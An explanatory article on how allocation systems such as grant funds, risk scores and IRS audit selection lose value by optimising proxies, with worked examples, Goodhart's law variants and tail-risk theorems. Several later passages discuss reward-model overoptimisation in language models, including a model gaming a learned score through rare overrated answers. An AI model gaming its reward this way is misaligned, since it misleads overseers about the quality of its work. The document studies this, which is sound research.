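# How automated allocation systems miss large payoffs by optimising proxies, and how this is detected and corrected

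## What does it mean for an allocation system to choose by proxy?

An automated allocation system is software that decides, or recommends, which cases will receive a resource too scarce for all of them. Tax agencies use such systems to pick returns for audit, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, lenders to approve loans, and online platforms to fill the limited space on a screen. These systems nearly always work the same way. A statistical model trained on past cases scores each new case, and an allocation rule turns the scores into decisions by selecting the highest-scoring cases until the budget runs out.

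*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) models a planner who has a budget of, say, housing vouchers or preventive health screenings, and ranks people by the predicted chance that something will go wrong for them. The model assumes that the value of helping a person equals the probability that this person would have failed without the help. Under that assumption, ranking by risk is the same as ranking by value. The two rankings differ if some failures do far more harm than others, or if help does little for the people at highest risk.

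A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the outcome its owner wants. The true payoff is the value of that outcome, whether or not anyone measures it. The two often differ, because the system's score has to predict something measurable and the organisation usually wants something else. For example, courts care about crime but have records of arrests, and health systems care about illness but have records of spending. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making* (2022) calls this mismatch target misalignment, and uses the term omitted payoff bias when a system is built around one goal but its owner has several. Often no direct measure of the outcome is available. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) considers a setting where nobody can observe the ideal target, developers have several reasonable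 proxies, and the evaluation of a model can depend heavily on which proxy the evaluator picks.

### Five applicants and two grants

Some notation makes the loss precise. Suppose there are *n* cases, each costs the same, and the budget pays for *k* of them. (With unequal costs, payoff per unit of cost takes the place of payoff in most of what follows.) Write vᵢ for the true payoff of selecting case *i*, and V(S) for the total true payoff of a selected set S. The proxy allocation, S(proxy), contains the *k* cases with the highest predicted proxy. The oracle allocation, S(oracle), contains the *k* cases that a decision-maker would choose if every true payoff were known in advance. Then:

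forgone payoff = V(S(oracle)) − V(S(proxy))

Nobody can run the oracle allocation, but it is a useful benchmark, much as *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) defines a planner's regret against the best allocation in hindsight.

Take a fund with five applicants who all ask for the same sum, and money for two. A project that fails pays nothing.

| Applicant | Chance of success | Payoff if it succeeds | Expected payoff |
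|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.60 | 3 | 1.80 |
| D | 0.10 | 100 | 10.00 |
| E | 0.30 | 20 | 6.00 |

If the fund ranks by chance of success, it picks A and B. Its hit rate, the share of selected cases that turn out positive regardless of the size of the payoff, averages 92.5%, and its expected payoff is 1.85. If it ranks by expected payoff, it picks D and E. The hit rate falls to 20%, and the expected payoff rises to 16, more than eight times as much.

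Backing D and E is the better choice, but it looks worse most of the time because both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, while A and B almost never both fail. Anyone who compared the two rules over a single round would probably conclude that the fund should keep backing A and B. Over ten independent rounds with similar applicants, the chance that the D-and-E rule returns nothing drops to about 1%.

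A fund that gets only one round, and cannot survive a round with no payoff, has a real reason to prefer A and B. That preference belongs in the definition of the true payoff, where the owner can state how much caution is worth. Choosing by hit rate builds in a great deal of caution by accident. A cautious funder who counts each payoff at its square root, so that 100 is worth only ten times as much as 1, would choose E and C, and would still rank D above both A and B.

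### The part of the loss that accuracy can fix

The oracle does better than 16, because it knows which projects will succeed. If the five outcomes are independent, the best two projects in hindsight pay 18.72 on average. So the fund that chose A and B forgoes 16.87, and the loss splits in two:

forgone payoff = [V(S(oracle)) − V(S(value))] + [V(S(value)) − V(S(proxy))]

S(value) is the allocation produced by ranking options on the best available estimate of true payoff, which here selects D and E. The left bracket is the prediction gap of 2.72, the loss that remains even when the system optimises the right target, because nobody can predict payoffs perfectly. The right bracket is the objective gap of 14.15, the loss from optimising the wrong target, which makes up about five sixths of the total.

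A better model can narrow the prediction gap, but only up to a point. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* divides a model's error into excess risk, which more data or a better method can reduce, and an irreducible part that no model can remove with the information it has. If the chances in the table are the best that anyone could give, the whole 2.72 is irreducible, and the fund could reduce it only by learning more about the applicants before it decides. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) works out how to do this when a planner can screen some cases near the cut-off. In one test, on a distribution of risk constructed to be awkward, the optimal choice of whom to screen gave a precision 3.5 percentage points higher than a fixed band placed symmetrically around the cut-off, and 12.2 points higher than another fixed band that did little better than no screening. But precision is a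 hit rate, so a planner could gain all of those points without narrowing the objective gap.

Even a perfect model of success, which identifies in advance exactly which projects will work, would not close the objective gap, because a rule that ranks projects by success counts all successes equally. When A, B and D are all going to succeed, the rule gives no preference to D and picks two of the three at random. Averaged over every possible outcome, the fund would collect about 11.6, compared with the oracle's 18.72. The prediction gap would be zero, so the remaining difference of 7.1 would all be objective gap.

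The objective gap shrank in that case because a project that will certainly succeed at least gets into the draw, but the gap isn't guaranteed to shrink. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that extra information can improve predictions of the proxy while worsening predictions of the true outcome. Their running example is arrest as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there. A model that predicts future arrests will nevertheless raise that person's score once it has neighbourhood data, which makes the score a better predictor of arrests and a worse predictor of crime.

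Their theorem states the condition for squared error. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z the one that a developer thinks of adding. Both models learn to predict Y′. Then:

change in error on Y = (extra variance in Y′ that Z explains) − 2 × (average covariance, given X, between the larger model's prediction and Y)

The more a new feature improves predictions of the proxy, the more closely the new predictions must track the truth to justify adding it. If the proxy equals the truth plus independent noise, the ordinary advice to use more data holds. Systematic error causes the damage, and the data usually can't show whether it exists. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 real felony cases but had to simulate the offending, because no one observes it. The smaller model did better when they assumed that, at equal age and record, people arrested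 in high-policing areas were less likely to reoffend, and the larger model did better when they assumed a strong enough link the other way. Their health example does include a measure of illness, in synthetic records modelled on real patients. Of two models trained on those records to predict cost, the one with 128 predictors found more high-need patients than the one with 150, at every programme size.

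For linear regression, *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy* (2024) proves a lower bound on the error that a model trained on a proxy makes in predicting the true outcome.

Developers can also create an objective gap just by training for accuracy, which counts every case equally. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that this is an implicit statement about social preferences, and that weighting each correct prediction by its value to the person concerned turns accuracy into an explicit measure of welfare. The size of the gap between accuracy and welfare is an empirical question. On an income-prediction task built from US census survey data, *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) reports that such weights improve welfare significantly for relatively little loss of accuracy. The values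 in that experiment were simulated, so it does not measure the gap in any real agency, but it shows that two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ considerably in the welfare they produce.

### Why the operator does not see it

Even a loss this large does not appear in the fund's records, because the fund learns how a project turned out only if it funded the project. After a hundred rounds of choosing A and B, the records contain 200 funded projects, none of them like D or E. About 185 of these succeeded, and each success was worth 1. A new model trained on these records will have no example of a large payoff to learn from.

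Selective labels are outcomes known only for the cases a system selected. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term to Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem* used the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. The same problem arises wherever a decision determines whether an outcome can be observed. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes that lenders see repayment only on loans they make and employers see job performance only from people they hire. According to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), child welfare agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the families they decided to investigate.

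Similar cases that were approved can be used to fill in missing outcomes only if the people who made the earlier decisions relied on nothing outside the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with the harder situation, in which a decision-maker, such as a judge, sees things that the recorded data leave out. Two defendants who look identical on paper may then differ in the very respect that led the judge to hold one of them.

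D'Amour encountered this asymmetry as a graduate student, while consulting for a microlending company that wanted to compare a model with its human loan officers. Where the model would have refused a loan that the officers made, the company could check the repayment record to see whether the borrower defaulted. Where the model would have made a loan that the officers refused, there was no record to check. Drawing on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, D'Amour shows that when a single live system produced the data, the uncertainty about how a new system compares with it is proportional to the share of cases that the live system refused and the new one would accept. The fund refused both D and E, so it can learn from its own records that A sometimes fails, but not what D was worth.

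### Goodhart's law

The fund's proxy was poor from the start, because the most likely successes in the table are also the smallest. Many other proxies at first correlate strongly with what their owners want, but lose that correlation once decisions depend on them. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account reposted online, Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that governments had chosen. In July 1975, at a conference in Sydney, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure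 on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his paper, *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, as the first reference to Goodhart's law.

The version most people know came two decades later, from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern cited Hoskin in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on audit in British universities, and gave the law its now familiar wording, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target.

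The popular form of Goodhart's law claims more than Goodhart did. He was describing a correlation between something a central bank could steer and something it cared about. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* gives the example of a thermostat, which measures and targets a room's temperature without making temperature a worse measure of warmth. On this reading, the law warns about intermediate targets, not all targets, and an organisation that can measure what it wants should aim at that directly. This is persuasive for thermostats and smallpox counts, but less helpful to a court or a hospital, which often has no such measure.

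### A bad fit and a gamed measure

The fund's rule left out the size of the payoff from the day the fund adopted it, so the loss did not require anyone to misbehave. None of the five applicants reacted to the rule, and no relationship between the proxy and the payoff broke down.

Gaming requires someone who knows the rule and gains from a high score. Suppose E learns that the fund ranks by chance of success, and rewrites its proposal as a modest project with a 97% chance of success and a payoff of 1. E now heads the list. The fund's hit rate goes up, but no rule can choose the project worth 20, because E no longer proposes it. The forgone payoff as defined above doesn't include this loss, because it only compares allocations among the cases submitted.

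Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, draw a similar distinction. Three of their four types of failure can happen without an opponent. In the fourth, which they call "adversarial", another party with different goals breaks the link between metric and goal. That party may be inside the organisation. Goodhart observed that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation to do so.

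The two problems show up differently in tests on old cases. Such a test can reveal a proxy that fitted badly from the start, if someone obtained the true payoffs, including those of cases the system would have refused. A measure that people have learned to game may pass the same test, because the old cases date from before anyone had a reason to game it. Some failures are hard to assign to either problem. Most people would describe teaching to the test as gaming by teachers, but *goodhart as epistemologist* attributes it to an exam that does not test for the outcomes its designers wanted.

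## How can a good score on the metric hide a large loss?

The fund in the example above has a hit rate of 92.5% but misses nine tenths of what the oracle would collect, because the hit rate ignores the size of each payoff. Other proxies leave out different information, and six simplifications can produce a high score even when the allocation is poor.

### Predicting whether, and not how much

Write pᵢ for the chance that case *i* turns out positive and sᵢ for what it is worth if it does. A model trained on yes-or-no labels estimates only the chance:

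proxy = pᵢ, true payoff = pᵢ × sᵢ

The loss from ranking cases by their chance of a payoff depends on how much the payoffs vary in size compared with how much the chances vary. Suppose a tax agency can audit either 100 small returns, each with an 80% chance of an error worth 1,000, or 100 large ones, each with a 20% chance of an error worth 50,000. On average, the small returns yield 80 errors and 80,000 in revenue, and the large ones yield 20 errors and 1,000,000. The small returns rank higher because their chance of an error is four times as high, and the ranking doesn't include the size of the error, which is fifty times as large in the large returns.

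If the large payoffs are also the unlikely ones, choosing by the proxy can do worse than choosing at random. Two applicants drawn at random would bring the fund 7.86 on average, compared with 1.85 for the two most likely to succeed.

### Capping the outcome

Developers often cap extreme outcomes before they train a model, so that a handful of huge values won't dominate it. With a cap of *c*:

proxy = average of min(outcome, c), value removed = average of max(outcome − c, 0)

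If the fund records every payoff above 5 as 5, project D's recorded expected payoff is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and it drops to last place. C (1.8) and E (1.5) win the grants. Their combined true expected payoff is 7.8, less than half of the 16 available from D and E.

Capping recorded payoffs at the 99th percentile can hide a large loss even though 99 records in 100 keep their exact value. If payoffs follow an exponential distribution, the cap removes 1% of the total value. If they follow a power law in which the chance of exceeding *x* falls as x^(−1.5), it removes 14%, and if the chance falls as x^(−1.2), it removes 39%. Testing the model against capped records does not reveal the loss, because the records are missing the same value as the predictions.

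Capping a score protects against absurd values, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it rules out the worst effects of a faulty score. But they also point out that financial returns have extreme highs and lows, so a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

### Ranking by risk instead of by effect

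Let rᵢ(0) be the chance of a bad outcome for person *i* without help, and rᵢ(1) the chance with help. If every bad outcome does equal harm, then:

proxy = rᵢ(0), true payoff = rᵢ(0) − rᵢ(1)

A programme might have 100 places and two groups of people, either of which could fill them. Its help lowers the risk of a bad outcome from 80% to 78% in the first group and from 30% to 15% in the second. Ranking by risk gives every place to the first group and prevents 2 bad outcomes, when giving the places to the second group would have prevented 15. The risk model still scores well, because 80% of the people it selected would have had a bad outcome without help.

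The two rankings agree if help removes the same fraction of everyone's risk. In the example, it removes 2.5% of the risk in one group and 50% in the other. An organisation can't get these fractions directly from its case files, because each file shows a person's outcome either with help or without it.

### Cutting off the time horizon

Many benefits arrive over years. If bᵢ(t) is the benefit in year *t* and δ is the weight that the owner gives to a benefit one year later, then:

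proxy = bᵢ(1) + … + bᵢ(T), true payoff = δ·bᵢ(1) + δ²·bᵢ(2) + … with no end date

Suppose one project pays 3 a year for three years and stops, and another pays nothing for three years and then 4 a year for ten. A metric that counts only the first three years scores them 9 and 0, but over the full period they pay 9 and 40. An owner would have to discount the future at about 31% a year to prefer the first project, so impatience does not justify choosing it. The cut-off gives full weight to year three and none to year four, which is a very odd form of discounting. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) classes proxies that cover only part of the relevant domain as errors of scope.

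Organisations often try to get round the delay by finding an early outcome that goes with a later one, which in turn goes with the one they want. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that correlation does not pass along such a chain. Tall people are better at basketball and so are coordinated people, but taller people tend to be less coordinated. The possible damage has an exact limit. If the two links in the chain have correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂, the correlation between the ends can be as low as:

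ρ₁ρ₂ − √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²))

With both links at 0.7, this comes to −0.02. Most people would consider each link a good predictor, but the early outcome could still carry no information about the final one.

### Maximising a ratio

Return per unit of cost is a popular measure because it allows comparison between small and large projects. Write R for what an option returns and C for what it costs:

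proxy = R / C, true payoff = R − C

Suppose the budget is 10 and there are two indivisible options. One costs 1 and returns 5, and the other costs 10 and returns 30. Their ratios of return to cost are 5 and 3, so the ratio rule selects the smaller option, which leaves too little money for the larger one. The net gain is 4 instead of 20.

This failure happens because each option must be funded in full or not at all. With a budget of 1,000 and a hundred options of each kind, the same rule picks all the small options and ninety of the large ones. This spends the whole budget, and no other selection returns more. Ranking by payoff per unit of cost is therefore sound when each option costs little compared with the budget. It is also sound if the leftover money has a good enough use elsewhere. In the two-option case, the remaining 9 would have to return more than 2.78 per unit to make starting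 with the small option better.

Rating a manager on the ratio itself causes a different loss, which a larger budget does not fix. If the budget rises from 10 to 11, both options fit. Together they cost 11 and return 35, a net gain of 24, but the overall ratio falls from 5 to 3.2. A manager rewarded for the ratio will stop after the first option and hand back the remaining 10, because any project with a ratio below the current average lowers the average, however much it would add.

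### Selecting hard on a noisy proxy

The last of the six mechanisms does not require a badly chosen proxy. Let M be a proxy and V the true payoff, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of ρ and a joint normal distribution. Then V splits into a part that follows the proxy and a part that does not:

V = ρM + √(1 − ρ²) × Z, where Z is standard normal and independent of M

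An allocation rule selects the share α of cases with the highest M, which means every case above some threshold *c*. Selection on M does nothing to Z, which still averages zero among the selected cases. So:

average payoff of the selected = ρ × (average proxy of the selected) = ρ × φ(c) / α

Here φ is the height of the normal curve. For the top 1%, c is 2.33 and φ(c)/α is 2.67, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.6 gains 1.60 standard deviations. The oracle, which selects on V directly, gains 2.67.

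| Share selected | Average proxy score | Average true payoff | Loss against the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.02 | 1.35 |

The average proxy score in the second column equals the true payoff the oracle would earn, so an operator who treats the score as true payoff will believe the allocation is perfect. The oracle's advantage is always 40% of its gain, but grows in absolute terms as the budget shrinks.

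The share of the loss that counts as objective gap depends on how well the organisation could have predicted the payoff. If its best available estimate has a correlation of 0.8 with the payoff, ranking by that estimate would gain 2.13, and the loss of 1.07 splits evenly between the objective gap and the prediction gap.

Selection also distorts later checks of the proxy. Among the top 1%, the correlation between proxy and payoff is only 0.23, because the selected cases have nearly the same score and differ mostly in Z. An analyst who sees outcomes only for these cases would therefore judge the proxy far weaker than it is. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal errors this correlation falls to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. The paper calls this a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

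Their proof assumes that the error in the proxy is independent of the payoff. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption for the normal case. With *a* the variance of the payoff, *b* that of the error and *g* the covariance between them, and with *a* larger than *b*, the average payoff above a high threshold *m* is about:

m × (a + g) / (a + b + 2g)

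With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.67 when the errors are independent, 0.62 when g is 0.3 and 0.78 when g is −0.3. Dependence changes the size of the gain, but the payoff still rises without limit as the threshold rises. The paper calls this case benign.

### Heavy tails

The reassuring results depend on the normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues show that if the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the most likely reason is that one of them is enormous, not that both are fairly large. A proxy score is the sum of a payoff and an error, so if the error has the heavier tail, the highest scores belong to the cases with the largest errors.

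A few large errors can also hide a large loss behind a high correlation. Suppose 100,000 cases have standard normal payoffs, and the proxy equals the payoff except in 100 random cases, where an error adds 10. The proxy's correlation with the payoff is 0.95. With money for 1,000 cases, the rule picks the 100 cases with errors and the 900 best of the rest. It gains an average of 2.43 per case, close to the 2.67 from choosing by true payoff. With money for only 100 cases, it picks just the cases with errors, and the average gain is zero. The noisier proxy, with a correlation of 0.6, would have gained an average of 2.02.

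For errors of this sort, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how small a share of cases to select. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the payoff, selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counter-productive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and payoff. The limit is just under half of all cases for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = 0.99, and selecting the top 1% safely would require ρ = 0.99995. The rule is cautious, since the proxy with broken records has a limit of 32% but its allocations kept improving as the budget shrank to about 1% of cases.

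Real budgets limit how much selection is possible, so it matters how soon the harm begins. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulates choosing the best-scoring option out of N, for N up to 512. With normal errors, the true result kept improving as N grew. With Student's t errors, whose tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom fall, the true result rose and then fell at all six levels of correlation in the tests with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, which is close to normal, it never fell. In tests where the scale of the error varied, the largest drop left the chosen option worse than a random pick. One of the failing set-ups still had a rank accuracy of 0.828, so a general test of how well the proxy ranks cases could have missed the failure.

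Heavy-tailed payoffs raise the stakes in a different way, because most of the value sits in a few cases. Suppose payoffs are lognormal, meaning that their logarithm follows a normal distribution, and that the logarithm has a standard deviation σ of 2. If the proxy has a correlation of ρ with the log payoff, the selected cases hold this share of all the payoff there is:

share collected = Φ(ρσ − c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

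For the top 1%, the oracle collects 37% of the total and a proxy with ρ = 0.6 collects 13%, so the proxy loses about two thirds of what the oracle gets, compared with 40% of the gain when payoffs are normally distributed. But heavy-tailed payoffs do not cause such a loss when the proxy measures the payoff itself with independent, light-tailed errors, because only a truly large payoff can then produce a very high score. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise earlier results in which this combination shows no Goodhart effect.

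### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term Goodhart effect only when optimisation itself breaks the statistical relationship between a metric and a goal. They describe four ways this can happen.

The normal case above is their regressional variant. Selecting on a proxy that equals the goal plus noise also selects for noise, and they say that no choice of metric avoids this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this variant the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects the expected value. The two claims are compatible because correcting the expected value doesn't always change the allocation. In the example, the correction multiplies every score by 0.6, which lowers the reported 2.67 to an accurate 1.60 but keeps the cases in the same order. The correction recovers payoff only if some scores are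 noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 with a multiplier of 0.3 becomes 0.9, and falls behind a score of 2 with a multiplier of 0.8, which becomes 1.6.

In the extremal variant, the proxy works over the ordinary range but fails in the extreme region that selection favours. A developer may have fitted a simple formula to ordinary cases, or conditions may differ at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was designed for. A capped outcome is another example, since it matches the true outcome exactly in every ordinary case. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a text generator with three possible answers, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed score rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The generator gives the worst answer only 2% of the time, so the score and the acceptability have a correlation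 of about 0.88 over its normal output, but picking the answer with the highest score picks the worst one.

*Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. Mild selection may even seem to prove that the proxy works. In an example with five possible answers in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), keeping the highest-scoring of several random draws first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68. With more draws, the selection settles on an answer that the proxy overrates, and the true reward falls towards 0.10. A small pilot could easily stop at the peak and miss the decline.

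In causal Goodhart, the regulator doesn't just choose among existing cases but acts on the metric, or on something connected to it, and so changes how the metric relates to the goal. Manheim's example is a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for the number of questions. Students will ask more questions, but many of the new ones will get in the way of learning. Manheim and Garrabrant also give the example of someone who uses measured wind speeds to site a great many windmills, which will slow the wind.

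Applicant E's rewritten proposal falls under the adversarial variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two types. In the first, an agent who knows the regulator's metric can choose cases that score well on it and serve the agent's own ends, so the regulator's selection advances those ends. In the second, the regulator rewards whatever the metric counts, and people produce more of it. This is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred them to claim the reward.

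### Two theorems and their assumptions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine whose owner values L attributes of the world but whose proxy objective includes only J of them, where J < L. Increasing any attribute raises true utility but also uses more of a limited resource, so eventually one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. Each attribute has a lower bound, and the machine keeps improving the proxy as far as the resource allows.

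If this process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lower bound. This need not be harmful, but a further theorem identifies when it must be. The theorem requires that, for every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually leaves utility at or below *u*, however low *u* is, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary. Without it, at least one incomplete proxy can rise as far as possible while utility keeps returning to a fixed level or higher.

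Their illustration is a content recommender whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four attributes, and the proxy is the sum of the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and cannot fall below zero. As the system shifts resources evenly to the first two, the proxy climbs from 2 to 14.1. True utility starts at 16, peaks at 20 when all four attributes equal 5, and ends at 14.1. While the proxy rises 40%, from 10 to 14, true utility falls from 20 back to 16.

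The result fits systems that continually reallocate a shared resource, such as a recommender or an automated manager. A fund that ranks applicants once a year is safer, since it cannot lose more than its budget. The theorem describes the end of the process, so gains are still possible along the way. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves two related results about an agent with an under-specified objective. A sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that acts without any information about the objective, but if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, the same kind of proxy can improve on the status quo.

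Kwa and colleagues study errors in the proxy rather than omissions from it. Two of their theorems apply to selection above a threshold. In both, they model the proxy as V + X, the true payoff plus an error, and assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average.

The pessimistic theorem assumes that the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail, and that the payoff's tail is thinner than the error's by more than a factor of the threshold. As the threshold rises, the average payoff of the selected cases then falls back to the average of all cases, so extremely strict selection is no better than choosing at random. This is called catastrophic Goodhart. The optimistic theorem assumes that the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and that payoffs have no upper limit. The average payoff of the selected cases then grows without bound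 as the threshold rises.

They developed these results for training language models, where developers reward a model according to a learned score and penalise it for straying from its original behaviour. They prove that if the score is heavy-tailed, some model achieves an arbitrarily high average score while remaining arbitrarily close to the original. It does so by very rarely producing enormously overrated answers. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that choosing the best of *n* answers avoids this severe form of failure if the tail is thinner than any power law. Student's t errors, which made selection backfire in *Whether or Where?*, have power-law tails, so they do not meet that condition.

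The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the proxy's errors are independent of the payoff. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and, although one test was ambiguous, judged the scores more likely to be light-tailed. By their theory, such scores should be safe to optimise if the errors are independent. Yet in earlier experiments Gao and colleagues had found that optimising small reward models too far reduced true performance, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the payoff. In their example of such dependence, payoffs are normally distributed, and the proxy is exact for cases more than one standard deviation from the average but noisy for the ordinary cases in between. The noise is also normally distributed and averages zero at every payoff, so nothing looks wrong. But at a high enough threshold, nearly all the selected cases are ordinary ones with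 lucky noise, so the average payoff of the selected cases approaches a limit instead of growing without bound. Kwa and colleagues put this limit at zero, but it works out at one standard deviation above the average, because the lucky cases come increasingly from the top of the ordinary range.

A heavy-tailed error in the metric can also do more harm when the error and the payoff are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur with small payoffs, so selecting for high scores drives the payoff to its minimum instead of its average.

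### When a proxy is harmless

A proxy costs nothing if it selects the same cases as the best available estimate of true payoff would at the budget cut-off. More generally, the objective gap comes only from cases that change places:

objective gap = (payoff of cases wrongly left out) − (payoff of cases wrongly let in)

Mistakes far from the cut-off don't reduce the payoff, and neither does any transformation that keeps the predictions in the same order. Suppose the fund caps its predictions at 5 instead of capping the recorded outcomes. D and E, with predicted payoffs of 10 and 6, both drop to 5 but still beat everyone else, so the fund chooses correctly. If it had money for only one grant, it would have to break the tie between D and E, and half the time it would choose E and lose 4.

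The loss can be bounded if the proxy's error is at most *e* for every case. A wrongly selected case must score at least as high as the one it displaced, so the loss from each swap is at most 2*e*. The error bound has to hold for every case the rule might select, and tests usually don't establish that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, stresses that an error which looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the options that optimisation reaches. This happened with the broken records, which were one case in a thousand but the only cases selected under a tight budget.

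A proxy's overall correlation with payoff doesn't determine whether the proxy is harmless. Suppose a label records only whether a case is in the top 1% by payoff. If payoffs are normally distributed, the label's correlation with payoff is just 0.27, yet selecting by it matches the oracle exactly when the budget covers 1% of cases. The broken-record proxy had a correlation of 0.95 but gained nothing when the budget covered 0.1%. The label is harmless only at the 1% budget. If the budget doubles, the rule fills the second half at random, and the average gain drops to 1.32, against 2.42 for the oracle.

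## How much revenue is missed when tax audits chase likely errors?

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about 0.5% of individual tax returns in 2016, half the rate of 2010, and it estimates the annual gap between taxes owed and taxes paid at around $440 billion. For decades it has favoured auditing returns that probably contain an error. Tax auditing is one of the few fields where researchers can estimate what that choice costs, because the IRS also audits some returns at random.

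### How the IRS selects returns

Since the 1970s the IRS has used classification models to predict whether a taxpayer has misreported. The details are confidential, but *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) describes the traditional method as a form of linear discriminant analysis. This technique combines the entries on a return into a weighted sum that best separates returns with errors from those without. The remaining audits come from simple rules that flag suspicious returns and from a smaller number of tips.

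Many audits concern refundable credits, which pay money even to people who owe no tax. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains how the IRS chooses these audits. Staff run a planning model that sets how many audits of each type to do each month. They can weight four objectives: the dollars brought in, the share of audits that result in no change, the time an audit takes, and the share of taxpayers who respond. In recent years they have set the model to maximise dollars.

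An automated system called the Dependent Database then picks most of the individual returns for audit. It checks the children on each return against federal records of custody and births, and flags discrepancies. Until 2024, a scoring model rated each flagged return by how likely an audit was to change it, and the IRS worked down from the highest score until it reached its planned workload. The money at stake affected the mix of audit types, but the scoring ranked returns with a likely small error above those with an unlikely large one.

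The no-change rate is the share of audits that leave the tax bill as it was, the opposite of a hit rate. The IRS has good reason to keep it low. Auditing an honest taxpayer recovers nothing and wastes time on both sides, and if the audit takes place before the IRS pays a refund, a low-income family may wait months for money it needs. But like the hit rate, the no-change rate ignores the size of each error.

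The no-change rate also counts unanswered audits as if they had found errors. If a taxpayer doesn't answer the IRS's letters, or sends too little evidence, the IRS disallows the claim and records a change. GAO calls these default audits. In fiscal years 2017 to 2022, between 25% and 36% of Dependent Database audits ended because the taxpayer didn't respond. Suppose that out of 100 audits, 60 prove an error, 10 find nothing wrong and 30 end without a reply. The official no-change rate is 10%, but among the people who replied it is 14%.

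Planners use past results to decide which types of return to audit next, so they may audit more of the types whose filers tend not to answer letters. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond than others, and poorer taxpayers often move house or lack the bank records that would support a claim. The officials also said that past research had not found many eligible people among those who didn't respond, and that counting non-response as an error overstates non-compliance to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others. Even if the overstatement is similar, families entitled to a refund can still lose it when they don't respond.

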